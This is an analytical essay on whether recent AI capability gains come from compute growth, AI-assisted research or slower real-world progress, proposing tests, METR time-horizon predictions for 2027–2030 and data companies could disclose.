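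Experts have also expected a long delay between AI gaining an ability and people using it, though their forecasts are old for a field moving this fast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is weak evidence about the actual delay, because the forecast for full automation had moved 48 years closer since the previous survey, and a change in wording alone could shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

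Even substantial use of AI can have a small effect on productivity figures at first. The 2024 estimates were that AI was used in 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that it made people about 25% more productive while they used it. If use rose to a fifth of all working hours over ten years, with the same benefit per hour, productivity would end up 5% higher, or about half a percentage point a year. That would be valuable but easy to miss in a single year's statistics. If AI came to be used in half of all hours and doubled output in each of them, productivity would rise 50% over the same decade, or about 4% a year. Spending on AI is growing fast enough to make such a change conceivable, but surveys of workers suggest an economy much closer to the first case.

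## What evidence would show the claim right or wrong?

Most of the published evidence fits three explanations of the recent pace, which lead to very different forecasts:

- **Compute sets the pace.** Capabilities improve in proportion to the growth of research compute, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.
- **AI-assisted research sets the pace.** AI systems now improve methods so much that progress would continue almost as fast if compute grew more slowly.
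- **Progress is ordinary in real work.** Benchmark scores rise quickly, but the amount of work people can safely hand over grows slowly, whatever happens to compute.

The claim about real work can be true alongside either of the others, because it concerns a different measure.

### Predictions for 2027 to 2030

The table shows how quickly task length would double under each explanation. The first two columns of predictions are for METR's benchmark at 50% success, and the last is for a company's own tasks at 80% success.

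| Growth in compute | Compute sets the pace | AI-assisted research sets the pace | Progress is ordinary in real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% a month | 3.6 months | 3.6 months or less | about 18 months |
| Halves, to about 5% a month | 7.2 months | about 4.2 months | about 18 months |
| Falls to 1.4 times a year | about 12 months | about 4.5 months | about 18 months |

The benchmark predictions start from METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and assume that compute was growing 10% a month when METR measured it. The predictions in the column for AI-assisted research also assume that 28% of progress comes directly from compute, the share calculated earlier for Anthropic, and that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The assumption about algorithms is an extreme case, because the experiments used to improve them also need chips.

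The last column is extrapolated from OpenAI's coding agents, whose estimated 80% horizon rose from 13 to 17 minutes between March and October 2026. At that growth rate, the horizon would reach just under two hours by the end of 2030.

Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would slow two or three years after compute growth does, while Whitfill and colleagues expect most of the slowdown within months. If Redwood Research is right, steady progress in the year after compute growth slows would be only weak evidence against the compute explanation.

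### Comparing developers

The easiest test is to compare companies whose compute grows at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If progress were proportional to compute growth, Anthropic's models would improve 1.26 times as fast as OpenAI's (ln 4 / ln 3).

According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), Anthropic's internal capability index has recently risen about 29 points a year, and OpenAI's has risen 16.4. Anthropic's rate is about 1.8 times OpenAI's, which looks like too large a difference for compute alone to explain. But the two indexes use different tests, spending includes the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic may have been catching up.

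dprkay also refitted the Anthropic scores that METR published, leaving out the Sonnet models. They fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, compared with METR's figure of 1.9. An unusually large training run could cause such a jump, so Mythos's training compute would help to explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This could be consistent with METR's conclusion that training compute was not the cause, since companies also spend on experiments and staff.

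In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that total includes reinforcement learning. 10²⁶ FLOP is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 and less than a fifth of its estimate for Grok 4, both from 2025.

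This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the compute explanation, in which the size of the training run determines how good the best model is. It doesn't rule out a version based on total research compute, because Anthropic may have used far more compute on experiments. Nesov, replying to backslashN, adds that "most" allows for exceptions, so the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. His estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for the leading models of 2026 could still be right for the largest ones.

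### Equal compute in different years

Training models with the same compute but with methods and data from different years would show how much of the improvement comes from better methods and data rather than larger runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Runs of 10²³ FLOP would be a much better guide to frontier models. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips could finish one such run in about three days, or all nine combinations of three model designs and three data sets in less than a month.

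Such an experiment would show how much methods have improved, but not whether researchers needed growing compute to find them. It would also have to include reinforcement learning. Redwood Research predicted in 2025 that a new model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods wouldn't be much worse than o3, then one of the best models. Anthropic's disclosure makes that prediction more plausible, but nobody has published the experiment.

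Companies have started to release part of what outsiders would need to make this comparison with real models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the pretraining prediction error of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the error fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the speedup mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It didn't publish how much compute each model used, so outsiders can't check that explanation.

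Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He points out that prediction error misses the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same error, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than either, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3.

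### Withholding compute or AI agents

A company could test what limits its research by giving randomly chosen teams half their usual experimental compute, and separately taking AI agents away from half the teams in each group. After a few months, reviewers who didn't know which teams had which resources would measure how much each team had cut the cost of a standard training run. If compute is the main limit, teams with less of it should fall behind whether or not they have agents. Teams couldn't share their results with each other during the trial, which would be expensive for the company.

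A survey at OpenAI gives a hint of what such a trial might find. OpenAI reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of the team's staff. Suppose research effort is proportional to computeʷ × staff¹⁻ʷ. The two losses would reduce effort equally if 0.7ʷ = 0.6¹⁻ʷ, which gives a *w* of about 0.59. Compute would then have more weight than staff, and the agents would raise research effort by about 23%. Answers to a hypothetical question may be far off, but the estimated effect is much smaller than the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

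Anthropic has added six weeks of safety work before the large-scale training of each new model, which creates a small natural experiment. It will review the policy in January (Dima 2026, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*). If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-week delay would leave a model's time horizon 23% shorter than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small to detect from one model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards, so a slowdown could have more than one cause.

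Repeating METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun would be easier. According to The Decoder, the test didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. If newer models can find large improvements in the speedrun without more chips, that would support the idea that AI can speed up research even when compute stops growing.

### New tasks and finished work

High scores are weaker evidence of general ability if a model trained on the test questions or on very similar ones. A model can't have trained on tasks written after its training ended, but it may have trained on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* argues that companies train their models on the same kinds of work METR tests. It also points out that METR's earlier suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the best models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

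Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks that add new questions every month, tests that generate tasks as they run, and private test sets with strict access controls. Such tests need constant renewal. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar games without instructions, the best score in July 2026 was 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%.

Testing the ordinary-progress explanation requires a measure of completed work. A company could save a random sample of its employees' requests, with copies of the files they were working on, and run every new model on them. Reviewers would judge whether the results were good enough to use. In OpenAI's data, employees may have given agents harder work over time, which could have hidden an improvement. Testing every model on the same tasks would avoid this problem.

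Surveys are an easier way to check. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew from earlier research that people overestimate these gains.

Revenue reflects what customers are willing to pay, but it can give a false impression of acceleration. Todd says OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company speeds up. A better sign of acceleration would be tenfold growth continuing once Anthropic earns most of the revenue.

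### How many models a test would need

If the growth rate of compute halves and the growth rate of METR's time horizon falls in strict proportion, the horizon's doubling time will rise from 3.6 to 7.2 months. How soon anyone could confirm the change depends on how precisely METR measures each model's horizon.

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is about two doublings wide, a standard error of 0.5 doublings. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of 0.95. If METR measures *n* models released Δ months apart, each with standard error σ, then:

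standard error of the trend = σ / √(Δ²n(n² − 1)/12)

For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 95% confidence level, the two trends have to differ by about 2.8 of these standard errors. With a frontier release every two months, that requires:

| Doubling times to tell apart | Releases with Opus 4.5's precision | Releases with Opus 4.6's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 and 7.2 months | 7, over 12 months | 11, over 20 months |
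| 4.2 and 7.2 months | 9, over 16 months | 13, over 24 months |
| 3.6 and 4.2 months | 16, over 30 months | 24, over 46 months |

So METR would need seven to eleven releases to tell whether the doubling time had risen from 3.6 to 7.2 months. The middle row is the most useful for choosing between explanations, because it compares what AI-assisted research and strict proportionality predict after the same slowdown. Detecting the slight slowdown that AI-assisted research predicts could take nearly four years.

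These counts assume that the earlier trend is known exactly and that progress responds at once, so the real test would probably take longer. But some of the measurement error comes from the choice of tasks, and because every model is tested on the same tasks, the trend would be more precise than the formula implies. METR would also have to keep its task suite fixed, because changing it in January 2026 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth (METR, 2026).

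Researchers could publish the competing curves in advance and score each one against every new model's results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a similar method on past data, fitting several curves and comparing how well they predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four capability measures and attributes that acceleration to reasoning models.

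### How earlier forecasts did

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimates for Anthropic in October imply that AI sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.6. Greenblatt's forecast looks too low, but METR's estimate is so uncertain that the forecast could still be right. If the overall speed-up was 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, then AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range.

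*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, wrongly forecast that progress would slow that year. Its forecast that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2027 could still prove right. The essay also guessed that AI would double the pace of companies' research once models had a time horizon of about six months, perhaps in early 2028. But in October 2026, when the best public models had a horizon of about a week, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This suggests that AI helps researchers well before it can complete long projects alone.

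The AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario, from 2025, overestimated how quickly task length would grow, the opposite of the essay's mistake. According to Naam, it predicted that models would complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. In November 2026, METR measured about 40 hours for the best models. Even if "months" means only two, that is about an eighth of the predicted length, or eleven months behind at the current pace. Yet Anthropic's rate of progress doubled several months earlier than the scenario predicted. Like the essay, the scenario therefore expected research to speed up only once models could complete longer tasks than turned out to be necessary.

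The project has since updated its forecasts. That is sensible, but readers can judge its track record only if it preserves each version's date, probabilities and definitions. Sarma and colleagues say too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

One proposal is to name in advance the triggers for reconsidering longer timelines. One trigger would be AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. At the latest pace METR has measured, the 50% time horizon would reach two working weeks in about March 2027. Another would be AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, but there is no agreed way to measure that share.

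### The missing data

The most important missing figures are those for training and experimental compute. Without them, researchers have to estimate algorithmic progress using patchy data and what Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls dubious statistical assumptions.

| Missing data | What they would help to show | Who could release them |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for each model, with reinforcement learning listed separately | How much of each improvement came from a larger run | AI companies |
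| Experimental compute for each year | Whether algorithms improve faster than the compute used to test them | AI companies |
| Prediction error on a shared set of text | Whose pretraining is improving fastest | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers |
| The redacted parts of METR's report | How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI | Anthropic |
| Success on a fixed sample of real tasks | Whether useful work improves as fast as benchmark scores | AI companies |

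Companies keep these figures secret mainly because competitors could learn from them. McCandlish accepted that risk when he disclosed the limit on Claude's training compute, as did OpenAI when it published its prediction errors. But a company that discloses alone gives its rivals an advantage. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest agreements between companies or information-sharing arranged by governments. OpenAI goes further and says AI laboratories should be required to report signs that AI is accelerating its own development.

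Companies could allow a useful test without disclosing the size of any training run. The proportionality model depends on how fast compute grows, so an audited index of training and experimental compute, set at 100 for 2023, would be enough to check it.
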